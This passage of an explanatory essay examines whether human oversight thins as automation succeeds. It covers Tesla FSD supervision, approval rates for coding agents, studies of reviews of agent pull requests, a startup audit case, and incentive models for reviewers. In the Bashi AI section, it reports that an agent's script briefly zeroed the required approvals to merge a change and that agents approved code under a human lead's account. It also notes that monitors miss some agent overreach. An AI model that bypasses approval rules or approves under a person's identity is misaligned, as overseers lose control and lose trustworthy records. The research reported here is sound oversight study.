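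Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with two people in each car. It made the second person explicitly responsible for watching the road and the system as well as taking notes. When the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

### Tesla drivers and Full Self-Driving

Car owners now supervise systems that do much more than Pilot Assist did. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, makes turns and changes lanes, but it is still a Level 2 system, and Tesla's manual requires an attentive driver. Tesla has talked for several years about relaxing that supervision. Bishop (2023), in *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers*, reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had agreed with a Twitter user that people who had driven over 10,000 miles with FSD should not get reminders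 to hold the wheel. Musk was treating long experience as a reason for less monitoring, but in the IIHS trials, two of the three Volvo groups became more distracted with experience, and none clearly became less so.

In 2025 Tanya Topka, who heads defect investigations at the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, wrote to Tesla about a feature that suggested Full Self-Driving to drivers who seemed drowsy. She asked how this fitted with the company's instruction to stay attentive. She also cited two public statements from that August, one that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention" and another that the system was moving toward fewer "nags."

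Some owners have gone much further than Tesla's instructions allow. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes an NBC News investigation that found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted at the wheel, so the headline slightly overstates the finding. Tesla now tracks the driver's eyes and head with a camera, but owners have defeated it with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. One man who sleeps while FSD drives told NBC, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, cited the videos when he asked the federal government to act (also reported in Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026).

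People who post such videos are not a representative sample of Tesla owners, so the videos can't show how common this is. A 2022 survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, gives a better idea of attitudes, though for older systems. It found that 42% of regular Autopilot users felt comfortable letting the system drive without having to watch the road, compared with 53% for Cadillac's Super Cruise and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The wide gap suggests that attitudes depend heavily on the system's design, its marketing or the kind of person who buys it.

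### When watching may not be enough

Even an attentive driver may not have time to correct the car. In 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, into reports of cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. It counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries. In some cases the car had apparently stopped at the red light and then driven on. A driver who has just seen the car stop correctly has little reason to expect it to run the light. The agency is therefore examining how much warning drivers had and whether they could have responded.

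A second inquiry concerns sun glare, dust and other conditions that blind the cameras. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the system is supposed to detect poor visibility and alert the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it gave no warning until immediately before impact, if at all. The agency identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and moved the inquiry to a more advanced stage in March 2026. Drivers who have learned to wait for an alert are badly placed to take over when the cameras and the alert both fail.

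A report that driver assistance was engaged in a crash does not show that it caused the crash. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that NHTSA had opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes involving driver assistance. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more fatal crashes in November, using federal records with many details blacked out. In one fatal crash, the driver had overridden FSD, according to *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026).

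Popa writes that the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's FSD in April 2026, after 18 months of work and 1.6 million kilometers of European driving, and that drivers must pass a quiz before using it. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia then accepted the Dutch certificate without doing their own tests. EU rules allow this, and six separate test programs might well be wasteful. But six countries now depend on one assessment, which outsiders can't easily check because it is confidential at Tesla's request.

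Tesla has promoted Full Self-Driving to older people, for example in a video of a 93-year-old who uses it to visit her family. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, quotes lawyers who object that people with slow reactions or poor sight gain most from such a car but are least able to supervise it. These drivers may supervise the car poorly from the first day, however hard they concentrate.

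### What Tesla's safety figures measure

Drivers who relax can point to Tesla's own statistics. A letter to NHTSA from Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), says that Tesla's finance chief reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than a human-driven one, and that Musk showed a chart claiming "85% less crashes." The senators, who draw largely on a Reuters investigation, make four objections:

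- Tesla counted crashes in its own cars that set off an airbag. It compared them with a federal count of crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, which includes many milder ones.
- It compared its fairly new cars with all cars on US roads, which are older on average and have fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, whereas federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. If FSD makes a dangerous move, the driver takes over and the car crashes eight seconds later, Tesla's figures leave it out.
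- It relies on data that cars send automatically, and a badly damaged car may send nothing.

All four would make FSD look safer than it is. NHTSA's visibility inquiry supports the concern about missing data, since the agency believes limits in Tesla's records could have led to under-reporting. A fair comparison might still find FSD safer than a person driving alone, but outsiders can't make one because NHTSA does not require companies to report how many miles their cars have driven.

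Even perfect crash statistics would measure the car and its driver together. When an attentive driver stops FSD from running a red light and no crash occurs, the trip counts as safe. Because the statistics come largely from trips with an awake driver, they don't show how safe the car is when the driver is asleep.

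## Is human review of AI-written code getting thinner?

Programmers who use AI also supervise a machine that usually works well. Unlike drivers, they can stop and read the code before it affects anyone, and their reviews leave written records that researchers can count.

In code review, a colleague reads a programmer's pull request (the proposed change), comments on it, and either approves it or asks for changes. Someone then merges it, adding it to the version everyone works from. Many teams do this on GitHub, a website that records each comment, approval and merge under the account that made it.

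AI coding agents now write whole pull requests, and people can check their work at two points. An agent can ask permission before each action, such as running a command or editing a file, so someone might stop it from deleting a database. After it finishes, people can review the pull request and might find that the new code calculates interest wrongly.

### Letting the agent run

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each command and edit unless they changed the settings. With full auto-approval, it worked without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

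But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

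That is plausible, but people don't always interrupt an agent to check its work. Anthropic classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input no matter how closely anyone is watching.

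Some of the rise in auto-approval may have little to do with trust. Manual approval is the default, and some new users may just take a while to change the setting. Heavy users may also have been different from the start, like the Volvo drivers in group C. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the study came out the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

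Whether this loosens review depends on how many harmful actions each method stops, which Anthropic did not measure. An approval prompt comes before the action, but an interruption may come after it. The delay matters little if the user can undo the damage, and Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. Watching is a poor replacement for approving those actions, since the user may step in too late.

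### What a 93% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and describes "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The acceptance rate alone is not evidence of carelessness.

Suppose an agent asks to take 1,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful. A user who judges every request perfectly will approve 990 (99%), while one who approves everything without reading will approve 100%. At a 93% approval rate, users would be refusing 70 actions, at least 60 of them harmless. An approval rate is therefore almost useless for estimating *d*, the share of harmful actions that people catch, unless somebody knows which actions were harmful.

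Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate higher, at 97%, but also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. So users do push back, at least when there is something worth disputing. This fits Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which found that people make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of those about how to do it.

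The same announcement describes an experiment that did measure *d*. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

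This is much better evidence of inattention than the 93%. It is also close to what we would expect if a good track record loosens review, since testers caught less after a long run of harmless prompts. But tiredness or the rarity of dangerous commands could also produce this decline. Anthropic does not report randomizing when the dangerous prompt appeared, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic published the result to justify a new product setting.

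That setting, called auto mode, uses an AI model instead of the user to check the agent's riskier actions. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. In an earlier, harder test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions. Since 14 August 2026, it has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans, though the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

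Many users had already stopped checking individual actions. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost anything without approval. Anthropic also argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action. Human review at this first stage has clearly become thinner, partly because of users' choices and partly because of Anthropic's.

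### More pull requests get a review

The evidence on pull request review conflicts. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the histories of 2,860 GitHub projects that had received pull requests from both agents and people. In mid-2025, over half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the share for human-written pull requests, which stayed at about 14%.

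Other figures also suggest that review increased. The share of projects that merged every agent pull request without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours, compared with about eight hours for human-written ones.

This is the reverse of the loop in which success leads to less checking. Projects seem to have started by merging agents' work freely and then brought it into their normal routine. It's also possible that no project changed much, and the average fell because the projects that began using agents later were more cautious.

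Projects that sometimes skipped human review merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without it, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these projects were deciding what to review based on perceived risk. If so, skipping review of tests is questionable, because a bad test can let later errors through.

### Reviewers approve more and comment less

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, reached a less reassuring conclusion by looking at individual reviewers. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests between January and July 2025, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. Most of the other reviews were comments that neither approved the pull request nor formally asked for changes.

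Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general, since the approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the best explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose also tended to comment less. But reviewers would also comment less if the code had improved, so the drop in comments doesn't show whether they were checking less carefully. The insurer's manager had the same problem when the monthly report listed 40 errors instead of 80. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the agents' code got better, and that the agents received updates during those months.

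The paper gives one good argument that better agents don't fully explain the higher approval rates. A general improvement in agents should have affected new and experienced reviewers alike, but a reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the calendar date did. Some reviewers also assign the agents' tasks, though, and with practice they may have learned which tasks agents do well. In that case, their higher approval rate would be justified.

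The median time before a review was submitted also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. A pull request can sit unopened for most of that time, so the increase does not show that people read more carefully.

A follow-up on the same data slightly weakens the case for habituation. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, found that review comments stayed about as long, as technical and as likely to ask for a specific change. However, someone who approves a pull request without reading it usually leaves no comment, so the comments may come mostly from reviews in which people were still paying attention.

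The trends reported by Agarwal and colleagues and in *Habituation at the Gate* can both be true, although Agarwal and colleagues describe them as opposite. Agarwal and colleagues measured how many pull requests got any human review, which is the sampling rate, while Yu and colleagues looked for signs of review depth. Projects could review more of their agents' pull requests while each reviewer read less closely. The periods also barely overlap, since one dataset ends in July 2025 and the other shows its main change after that. Agarwal and colleagues' own figures suggest that agents' work gets a lighter review, since 50.2% of agent pull requests had no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human-written ones.

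### Who is the author?

The answer also depends on how researchers classify the person who told the agent what to do. Agarwal and colleagues sorted merged pull requests by who took part in the discussion and averaged the results across projects.

| People in the discussion | Agent pull requests | Human-written pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
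| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' code gets more independent review than human code depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the person who started the agent is an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agent pull requests had independent human review (the last three rows added together), compared with 48% of human-written ones (the last two rows). If the agent is only a tool, that person is the author checking their own work, and the figure for agent pull requests drops to 25.4%, about half the human figure.

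Neither definition is right for every purpose. The person who started the agent didn't write the code, so they may well spot a mistake in it, but they will find it hard to notice one in their own instructions. If a programmer tells an agent to charge interest from the wrong date and the agent does so, the programmer will probably approve the result, whereas a colleague might ask why the date had changed.

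The definition of human review also affects the hopeful trend. Agarwal and colleagues count a pull request as reviewed even if the only person in the discussion is the one who started the agent. They found that independent review grew only modestly, and that most of the improvement came from more pull requests getting some review, not from more people joining in.

The share of people's own pull requests that went without review also depends on the averaging method. It was about 14% when every pull request counted equally, but 30.5% when every project counted equally. Large projects carry more weight in the first average, so a few with strict rules can make review look more common than it is in a typical project.

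### When silence is not neglect

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests, and people visibly took part in only 16%. Within the same projects, though, people took part in 30.1% of agent pull requests and 30.8% of human-written ones. The low overall figure seems to be due more to the projects where agents work than to leniency toward agents.

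About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. Counting comments therefore overstates how much people evaluate agents' code.

Counting comments can also understate how much review takes place, because a maintainer may read a change carefully and merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues had to count such changes as unreviewed. An insurer's approval log can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a careless reviewer look careful.

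A lack of review is more worrying when a change affects the system that is supposed to catch mistakes, because an agent could make its own faulty work pass. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) studied pull requests from June and July 2025 that changed both a program and the files controlling how a project tests and releases it. Between 43% and 56% of the agents' merged pull requests of this kind had no outside review, and they typically merged in under 31 minutes. Pull requests of this kind made up less than 5% of agent pull requests, and they date from the months when Agarwal and colleagues found unreviewed merges most common.

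Soualhi and Suleiman also compared agents with human contributors who, like the agents, weren't allowed to merge changes themselves. The odds of human review were 63.7% lower for agents. The chance of review falls by a smaller percentage than the odds do. For example, if a human-written change had a 72% chance of review, an agent's change would have about a 48% chance.

Lighter review may be partly justified. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with as many human-written ones in popular Python projects. The agents' code was about as likely or less likely to introduce bugs, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. But projects had chosen to merge these pull requests, often after some review, so the result doesn't show how buggy agents' code would be without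 review. Agents also tended to get repetitive, well-defined tasks. Researchers usually find such bugs by tracing later fixes back to the code that caused the problem, so they miss any bugs that nobody has noticed yet.

### AI reviewers

Much of the review of agents' code comes from other AI systems. Duma and colleagues found that AI alone had reviewed 59% of the agent pull requests with any recorded review. The share was 53% for human-written pull requests in projects that had both kinds, so AI-only review is not specific to agents' code.

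Agents can produce far more code than people have time to read, which gives teams a reason to use AI reviewers. Anthropic went from merging about 2,500 changes a day in May to over 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). Simon Willison, a programmer who spoke with the company's Claude Code team, reports that the team still reviews critical changes manually but increasingly relies on automated review for the product's "outer layers."

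Until recently, GitHub's AI reviewer could comment on a pull request but could not give an approval that counted under a project's rules. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that it now can. Administrators must turn the feature on, and they can limit it to certain files. If someone adds new code after the AI has approved a pull request, the approval lapses, as a person's would. But a project that requires only one approval could now satisfy its rule without anyone reading the code.

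The approval appears under Copilot's name, so an auditor can see that an AI gave it, which is not true of every AI approval.

### Seventy-one approvals at Bashi AI

Bashi AI is a London startup whose software helps credit funds analyze borrowers' financial documents. In autumn 2026 it was preparing for an audit of how it protects clients' data, and wanted to show that a second person had approved every change to its code. In *Who Approved This?*, its technical lead, Manji (2026), checked whether the records showed this.

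From 3 October, GitHub accepted a change into the main version only if an account other than the author's had approved it and it had passed an automated test. By 16 October the company had merged 263 pull requests, not counting routine updates by a bot, and all of them met both conditions.

However, Manji was running many Claude Code sessions at once, all through Manji's GitHub account. One session read the other engineers' pull requests, checked the test results and submitted approvals, which GitHub recorded as ordinary approvals by Manji, the technical lead. The session's approval was the only valid one for 71 of the 263 merges (27%). Of those 71 changes, 57 also showed signs that an agent had worked on them, though the record listed a human author and a human reviewer.

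In some of those 71 cases, Manji had made the decision and the agent only passed it on, while in others Manji left the judgment to the agent. Nobody recorded which was which, so it is now impossible to tell. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product.

The other 192 merges had approvals from the accounts of the company's two software engineers, but these reviews weren't purely human either. One engineer had agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings and decided whether to approve. The engineer reported reading much of each change but not every line. This is still a real human check, but someone who mainly examines an agent's findings may miss whatever the agent missed.

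Both engineers said their reviews were most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data. One engineer ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automated system had passed it. The same engineer said that approving a change again after a routine update took "close to zero effort," but on GitHub it looks like any other approval.

From the records alone, review at Bashi AI appears to have become much stricter. Before the team began working under the rule in late September, only 103 of 391 merges had met both conditions. Once the rule was fully in force, every merge into the main version did. Studies of public projects largely have to count accounts, and a researcher who did that here would class the 71 merges as having independent human review. Nobody knows how often the same thing happens in public projects.

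The arrangement was the intended way of working at a company with three engineers, and Manji does not present it as a response to the agents' good record. Manji also managed the two engineers who answered questions about it. So the case is weak evidence that success loosens review, but it clearly shows how a project can keep a formal second check without anyone being able to tell whether a second person made the decision.

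Sharing Manji's account also let the agents change the approval rule. On 29 September, before the rule was fully in force, an agent's script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the requirement ten seconds later. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, letting only people change the rules, and counting approvals only from a list of named people. Bashi AI's agents were still using Manji's account three days after the study period ended.

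## Why do reviewers trade thoroughness for speed on AI-generated work?

One of Bashi AI's engineers read much of each change but not every line. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, called this kind of compromise an efficiency-thoroughness trade-off in his 2009 book *The ETTO Principle*. People can rarely be as fast and as careful as their work demands, so they keep giving up some of one for the other. According to a passage quoted in AeroSafety World's *Push and Pull* (2009), when demand for output is high, people cut thoroughness until they reach their targets, and when demand for safety is high, they slow down.

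### Why the shortcut usually works

Hollnagel regards these trades as normal and necessary. In slides on the principle, Hollnagel (2013) describes air traffic controllers at Frankfurt who shorten the official wording when they greet an arriving flight. Each arrival takes about 14 radio transmissions, so with 50 arrivals an hour, saving one second per transmission frees more than 11 minutes. Hollnagel points out that finishing early also gives people a buffer against interruptions, which they can seldom predict, and time to think about how to do the job better.

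The slides also retell a story from 1931 about a man who lost his thumb to a circular saw. He had a stick for pushing boards past the blade but used his fingers because it was quicker. He had done so about 20 times a day for three months, or more than 1,500 times, without injury. Hollnagel argues that the same habit produced all the successes and the accident. People praise the speed until something goes wrong, then say the worker should have been thorough.

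Hollnagel concludes that making such a trade is "never wrong in itself." That seems too generous to the saw operator, who risked a permanent injury to save a few seconds. But it's a useful warning against judging a reviewer only by the one bad letter that got through.

### Rules of thumb for an AI draft

Hollnagel collected the phrases people use to justify a shortcut. *Understanding and using the ETTO principle* (Hounsgaard, 2018) lists 17 of them, and several apply easily to someone reviewing AI drafts.

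A draft's appearance used to be a better guide to its quality. A colleague who writes a letter in a hurry often leaves signs, such as a misspelled name or a paragraph that stops short, and the reviewer knows to look harder. An AI-drafted insurance letter can wrongly say that a policy covers a garage and still be as well written as a correct one. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that as AI output becomes more polished, reviewers learn less from surface checks and need deeper checks, which take more effort, to get the same assurance. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, notes that readers also tend to believe text that is easy to read.

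Cao cites a report on 300 papers submitted to ICLR, an AI conference. At least 50 contained invented citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed. Looking up the references would have exposed the invented ones. Reviewers may never have looked up many references, so this doesn't show that they have grown careless. Skipping that check may just have become riskier.

The rule "It is normally OK, there is no need to check" applies even to drafts that look odd. *Being Efficient?* (2022), an article by the diving-safety company The Human Diver, explains the rule as telling yourself that something may look suspicious but always works out in the end. A claims reviewer might notice an unfamiliar phrase about outbuildings and approve the letter anyway, because the AI is right 99% of the time. That is the wrong figure to rely on because it is an average over all letters, and letters that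 strike an experienced reviewer as odd are probably wrong more often.

Reviewers may skip a check because they expect someone else to do it or believe someone already has. Hounsgaard describes both in a Danish health service. A family doctor read only the headings of CT scan reports, which normally worked and left more time for patients. But the hospital's agreed procedure was to put only the main finding about suspected cancer in the heading, so other findings that needed action appeared only in the full text. Doctors at a spine center, who had to assess every referral the same day, usually skipped the scan, partly because the hospital and the family doctor had already checked it. Although everyone had a sensible reason, they could all miss an important finding.

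Sometimes the earlier check was done but didn't cover what the reviewer needed to know. Patient Safety Solutions' *ETTO's* (2009) retells Hollnagel's story of a sightseeing plane with unreliable fuel gauges, whose crew measured the fuel by dipping the tanks. One day the pilot asked whether anyone had dipped the main tanks, and a technician truthfully said yes. But the main tanks held only the reserve that day, and the fuel for the flight was in the auxiliary tanks. The engines failed soon after takeoff, and the crew made an emergency landing.

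AI makes this mistake easier to make because it can supply both the draft and the earlier check. If a second AI system marks a letter as "checked," the reviewer may not know whether that system compared the letter with the policy or only looked at the tone and the customer's name.

### When the volume triples

A claims handler who writes letters sets their own pace, but one who reviews AI drafts has to keep up with the system. Hollnagel calls the second situation information "push." He says that when new material keeps interrupting people, they tend to choose efficiency because it helps them stay in control.

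Suppose a reviewer has six hours a day for reading and spends six minutes on each letter, which allows 60 letters a day. If the AI starts producing 180 a day, the reviewer can spend two minutes on each or leave 120 unread. The reviewer could also compromise, for example by reading 90 letters for four minutes each, but can't spend six minutes on all 180.

The table applies this to the whole insurer, whose AI gets 1% of letters wrong. It assumes reviewers catch 80% of errors with six minutes of review and 40% with two.

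| Letters a month | What reviewers do | Errors caught | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Read all, six minutes each | 80 of 100 | 20 |
| 30,000 | Read a random third, six minutes each | 80 of 300 | 220 |
| 30,000 | Read all, two minutes each | 120 of 300 | 180 |

Reading every letter quickly is better here, because it takes a third of the time and still catches half the share of errors that a proper reading does. If two-minute reading caught less than about 27% of errors, reading a third of the letters properly would be better. Either way, far more wrong letters go out than before. To get back to 20 wrong letters with two-minute reading, the AI would need to cut its error rate from 1% to about 0.11%.

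Naito writes the constraint as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* is the time needed to review each one, and *C* is the reviewing time available. *V* can jump suddenly. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

Patent offices also provide some of the best evidence on what happens when *L* falls. Naito cites research on examiners who got fewer hours per application after being promoted. They then searched less and granted more patents, and on average those patents were less likely to be valid. No AI was involved, so the findings suggest that lack of time alone can make review more lenient.

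Hiring more reviewers helps, but maybe not for long. Naito calculates that if the reviewing load grows 30% a year, doubling the staff delays the overload by only 2.6 years. The calculation is meant for places like patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit work. An insurer's load should eventually level off because it has a limited number of customers to write to, but a software company has no such natural limit.

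Heavy workloads force people to give something up, but workplaces with similar workloads can choose differently. Grant and Guthrie (2017), in *Efficiency and thoroughness trade-offs in high-volume organisational routines*, studied how eight British medical practices handled prescription requests. Two of the practices were in poor urban areas, each with about 9,000 patients, eight doctors and 2,000 requests a week. One let an experienced receptionist issue and amend a wide range of prescriptions with little oversight. The other sent a doctor everything that wasn't already authorized for repeat use. Most practices that favored speed did so because of their workload, and Grant and Guthrie judged the more thorough approaches safer but harder to sustain. They relied on observation and interviews, so they couldn't measure how many errors each approach let through.

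### The cost of finding out

People also check less when checking is hard work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, 731 participants tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that sometimes gave wrong answers. Earlier research had generally found that explaining an AI's answer didn't stop people from accepting wrong ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that reading the explanations had often taken about as much effort as doing the task.

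Explanations didn't change how many wrong AI answers people accepted in easy mazes. In hard mazes, where an explanation saved a lot of effort, people accepted fewer. They also accepted fewer when the explanation was easier to follow or when they could earn more for being right. The researchers concluded that over-reliance is partly a choice, based on the effort and benefit of checking, rather than a fixed weakness of human thinking.

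An insurer could display the relevant policy clause beside each promise in the draft. But the AI might choose the wrong clause, and finding the right one is much of the reviewer's job.

### Why vigilance gets more expensive

If higher pay makes people check more carefully, an employer could try to raise pay to restore the lost attention. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 why this gets harder as AI improves.

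Suppose a reviewer values the effort of a careful check at $1, and so will skip it unless it brings in at least $1 on average. The insurer can't see effort and can only find out later whether each letter was right, so it pays a bonus for every correct one. A careful check catches 80% of errors.

| Letters wrong before review | How much a check raises the chance of a correct letter | Bonus needed per correct letter |
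|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 percentage points | $12.50 |
| 1% | 0.8 points | $125 |
| 0.1% | 0.08 points | $1,250 |

As the AI gets better, the reviewer's effort changes the outcome less often, so the bonus must be larger to make the effort worthwhile. The insurer also pays the bonus on nearly every letter, because nearly all of them are right anyway. At an error rate of 1%, it would pay about $1.25 million a month to catch 80 errors.

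In Dell'Acqua's model, the reviewer stops checking when the AI improves. Bastani and Cachon add that the employer may find it too expensive to persuade the reviewer to keep checking. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of the research, predicts that companies will delay adopting better AI, accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

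Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the problem affects every payment rule based only on whether the final work is correct. These rules include bonuses for a good month and spot checks of randomly chosen letters. With a simple bonus per correct letter, the minimum expected payment rises at least tenfold each time the error rate falls tenfold. For more elaborate rules, the minimum they proved can rise much more slowly, but it still grows without limit as errors become rarer.

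The proposed remedy is for the employer to plant mistakes in a small share of the drafts and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. If the insurer plants errors in 2% of its 10,000 letters, a reviewer who checks carefully will catch 160 of the 200. With a bonus of $62.50 for each, the reviewer earns $10,000 a month, or $1 per letter checked, however good the AI becomes.

This only works if reviewers can't recognize the planted errors without a proper check. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes the AI has made. The insurer would also need a reliable way to keep the 40 planted errors that reviewers missed from reaching customers. The theory assumes that the employer knows how effort affects accuracy and that the effect is the same for everyone. The paper's experiments used formulas to predict how workers would respond, so they don't show how actual reviewers would behave.

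An insurer that keeps the AI's original drafts could instead pay $125 for each real error a reviewer corrects, which would also cost $10,000 a month at the current error rate. But as the AI improved, these payments would become larger and rarer, and a reviewer might go weeks without earning one.

Yin and colleagues also assume that pay can't fall below zero, which rules out fines. Fines can work where the stakes are high enough. Courts have penalized lawyers for submitting citations that AI made up, and Cao argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because the penalty for getting caught outweighs the effort of checking. For a claims reviewer on a modest salary, a $125 fine for each wrong letter would be harsh, since even careful reviewers would together miss 20 a month.

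### "Looks Fine to Me"

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found in *Looks Fine to Me* that reviewers only sometimes know how much they are checking, though these models assume that they do. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, mostly students, about times they had accepted its work without examining it carefully.

Many of the interviewees' choices about how much to check were deliberate. They checked more when the stakes were high, and less when they were confident in the AI or short of time. One said they would decide to let the AI get on with the work once it was clearly doing a good job. But another admitted that when really busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Some only noticed how little they had been checking when something went visibly wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist. Interviews can't show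 how common such lapses are, because people can't report the ones they never noticed.

The researchers then had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a "silent defect," meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke a requirement. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds. The instructions warned participants that the automatic checks covered only basic functions.

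Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the required automatic check, but often the extra work couldn't have revealed the problem. They reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. To find the billing error, they could have entered a charge and an equal refund and checked whether the balance came to zero. In five cases, participants ran a test that exposed the defect but misread the result.

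Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. That gap probably exaggerates the benefit of taking more time, since someone who finds a defect also needs time to fix it.

Participants fixed 28% of defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after they had seen how their first solutions performed. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better targeted. Feedback, practice or both may have helped.

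A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the agent had obviously failed, but only 1 of 11 when they did one task with correct code in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the result only hints that even a very short run of success can relax a reviewer.

The study used short tasks with planted defects, and one participant said that checking more didn't seem worthwhile because the stakes felt low. People may be more careful with their own projects. The confidence ratings are harder to explain by low stakes, because someone who knowingly skips a check has a reason to report less confidence.

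### When speed is good judgment

Trading thoroughness for speed is often a skill. Hollnagel warns that if everyone tried to be thorough all the time, it would devastate productivity without necessarily making anything safer. Workers sometimes protest by following every rule to the letter, which reliably slows everything down.

A skilled reviewer spends more time where errors are likely. Suppose the insurer sends 30,000 letters a month, and 80% of the errors are in the 10,000 that discuss what a policy covers. If reviewers spend six minutes on each of those and skip the rest, they catch 192 errors and miss 108. Reading every letter for two minutes would take the same total time but miss 180. Reviewers can only do this if they know where errors are likely, which is why the Wharton summary recommends AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others over AI that is equally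 reliable at everything.

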